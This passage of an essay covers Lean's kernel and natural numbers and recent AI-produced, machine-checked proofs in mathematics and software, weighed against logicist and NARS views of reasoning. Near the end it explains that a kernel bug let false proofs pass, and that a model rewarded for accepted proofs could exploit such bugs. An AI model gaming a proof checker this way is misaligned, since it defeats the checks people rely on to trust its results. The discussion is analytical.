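4. Lean's kernel, a small program containing the rules of the logic, checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof.
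5. If the attempt fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, perhaps after splitting the theorem into smaller ones. During training, developers can also reward the model for accepted proofs, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whatever its source, so the model can guess, and wrong guesses do no harm beyond wasting time.

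The Logic Theorist searched for proofs using rules that people wrote. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof instead learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs, and it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a general-purpose model from OpenAI reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary prose, scoring 35 points out of 42.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the process on a much larger scale. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, and in 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. A team of agents followed a plan close to Wiles's original argument. They kept a plain-English description of each theorem they stated so that other agents could find and reuse it. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens (pieces of text), and the finished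 proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean.

### Where Lean gets its natural numbers

Lean does not start from the axioms of Peano Arithmetic. It defines the natural numbers as a type:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

Under this definition, zero is a natural number, the successor of any natural number is a natural number, and there are no others. Lean automatically generates an induction rule from it. For every property P of natural numbers:

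P(0) → (∀n (P(n) → P(Sn))) → ∀n P(n)

Lean's induction rule has the same form as the induction schema of Peano arithmetic (PA) but covers more properties. PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula of first-order arithmetic, while Lean has a single rule that applies to every property its language can express, including properties that involve infinite sets or ordinals.

PA's other axioms become theorems. Lean defines addition and multiplication by recursion, so equations such as x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y) hold by definition. To prove that zero is not a successor, we can define a property that is false of zero and true of every successor. If zero were a successor, the property would be both true and false of it.

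Lean therefore proves everything that PA proves, as well as Goodstein's theorem and the consistency of PA, neither of which PA can prove. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with the added assumptions, one for every natural number n, that there are n "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

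Reports on AI-written proofs often mention that a proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, they state that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that we can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that equivalent objects become equal when we group them together. None of them is about numbers. Lean's assumptions about numbers are in its rules for defining types, so the short list of axioms understates how much Lean assumes. A sceptic could make the same complaint about NARS, whose assumptions are also in its rules.

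### New theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem was already known, but AI systems have since proved many new results. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model generated the mathematical arguments, and staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. The model wrote the Lean proofs only after finding the arguments. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. In September, as Scientific American reported, another OpenAI proof with a Lean certificate showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids sometimes predict infinite speeds.

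On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of uncommented Lean, but no paper. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to adapt a method that had worked for a similar problem about curves. Within two days, Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels had accepted the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes those communities as having "full confidence" in it.

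Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI settled how quickly a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The obvious method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 other researchers had reached about n^2.371. OpenAI had found a method in October that lowers the exponent to 9/4, and in November it proved that this is the lowest exponent any method can approach, written ω. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the October result.

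*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the November proof, which works by contradiction. If some method achieved an exponent below 9/4, we could use it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But another theorem shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size.

OpenAI formalised the main result in Lean, though not everything in its 111-page paper:

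| Statement | In OpenAI's Lean proof? |
|---|---|
| ω = 9/4 over every field (number system with the usual arithmetic), for programs that add, subtract and multiply | Yes |
| Related results for rectangular matrices | Yes |
| ω = 9/4 for programs that can also divide | No |
| For every n from 2 upwards, at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary | No |

Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower the exponent over infinite fields, so the missing division makes little difference. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild of the 257,771-line Lean proof, which two separate kernels accepted.

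### Proofs about software

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into statements about every possible input up to a certain size, and Claude then proved those statements.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of the 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them, as it had the Busy Beaver proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации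 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines.

Software verification shows in practice how checking cases differs from proving a general statement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years, even though fuzzing had tried a great many cases. A reasoner that only counted successful runs would have become increasingly confident in those programs. However, a failed search for a proof may yield nothing. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe.

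### Where trust and discovery come from

A logicist can point out that people trust these results because the proofs are machine-checked. No one could read 17 million lines of Lean, and the model's record alone would not justify much confidence in each new result. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which it had formalised, after someone found a sign error.

Wang's side can reply that the discoveries did not come from deriving theorems from axioms. OpenAI's model found its ten arguments before it wrote any Lean. A language model has no statements that it can never give up. Its training adjusts billions of numbers that make some continuations more likely than others. Human mathematicians also work from uncertain beliefs. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2, though he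 saw no strong argument for it.

That example also favours the logicists, because a proof corrected the experts. NARS could have counted the experts' opinions, and each improvement on Strassen's method, as evidence that the exponent is 2. But Aaronson now assumes that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. This is a default conclusion based on experience, and Wang thinks all reasoning depends on such conclusions.

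Bobrow and Stefik proposed a similar division of labour in 1987, with logic to show that reasoning is sound and other methods to find it. These results do not vindicate either group's own design, since neither NARS nor the cognitive calculi produced any of them. Lean has no built-in operators for knowing or believing, and language models do not attach a frequency and a confidence to each statement. Axioms also contributed indirectly to the discoveries, because the models learned from proofs that people had written in axiomatic mathematics.

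The Riemann proof weakens one of the logicists' arguments. They value proofs partly because a proof can explain its conclusion, as the proof by cases does for Monty Hall. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. People may eventually simplify the proof, but for now they are certain of the result without understanding much about why it is true.

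### What each camp makes of language models

Bringsjord's group objects that language models contain no formulas or inference rules, and wants every assertion to come with a checkable argument. A model that writes Lean proofs provides such arguments in mathematics, and does so better than ShadowProver, the group's own theorem prover.

But even a model that had proved the Riemann hypothesis would fail the group's test for general intelligence, as the imaginary Larry did, because it stores no formulas to compare with a logicist agent's. This is a good reason to doubt the test. The group's other criterion, that an intelligent agent can justify its answers, gives a much more plausible result.

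Wang's objection is about learning, because he identifies intelligence more with the growth of skill than with skill itself. By that standard, a model with fixed weights could prove famous theorems and still have little intelligence. But the result can differ if we measure the whole system instead of the model alone. In the project on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents built up a library of theorems and used it in later proofs, so the whole system became more capable during those 11 days even if the model's weights stayed the same. Wang could fairly answer that this growth served one goal that people had chosen, whereas he wants a machine that can take on any task at any time.

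The results are also relevant to the four claims about PA, because language models can learn and use PA and much stronger systems even though there is no clear sense in which they are certain of PA's axioms.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. It can be proved in Lean that a − b + b is never less than a, whereas with ordinary subtraction the two are always equal.

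People have to read the statement to catch such differences, which is easiest when the statement is short and somebody else wrote it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so Alpöge and Claude did not have to write their own. As noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader of OpenAI's ten problems has to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

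Software is harder, because the statement has to describe both what a program should do and the machine it runs on. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the kernel checked. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust, and a mistake in those lines could make the rest irrelevant.

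*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) gives an example of what proofs can miss. A tester ran a verified program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code. The tests did reveal two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

AI can now do much of the deduction in machine-checked proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. McDermott made a similar complaint about common sense in 1987.

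The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A model rewarded only for accepted proofs would get the same reward for exploiting such a bug as for finding a real proof.

Running several kernels reduces this risk but can give false reassurance. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have Lean's bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Acceptance by two kernels is strong evidence against an accidental error, but weaker evidence against someone trying to fool both programs. The theorems follow from fixed axioms, but trust in the checking software depends on evidence that people can revise.

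### Work that no kernel can check

Much useful work has no formal statement to prove. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that even in programming, some bugs break only unwritten rules about how a program should behave, and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The company tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

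Research is harder still to check. A kernel can check whether the proofs in a paper are valid, but not whether the researchers asked a worthwhile question or identified the key findings. Another model could rate the work, but it might rate answers like its own too highly, so its ratings would be less reliable than a kernel's checks.

Wang designed NARS for situations where no procedure guarantees a right answer, but nobody has shown that it can do research of this kind. Bringsjord's inductive calculus can check the steps of an uncertain argument, but it must be given premises about what is important before it can determine whether the argument has picked out the most important finding.

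*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Bradley Allen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's broad knowledge in formal reasoning by having the model determine which basic statements are true, the role an interpretation plays in ordinary first-order logic. The model judges separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. It may do both, for example if it finds support both for and against the claim that a certain treaty was signed in 1848. The logic is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction like this does not imply every other statement.

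The rules of the logic are still sound, but here this guarantees only that conclusions follow from the model's judgments. If the model is wrong about the treaty, a valid derivation can still reach a false conclusion. Lean's kernel doesn't have this problem in pure mathematics, where the premises are the axioms. For facts about the world, someone still has to compare the model's judgments with evidence.
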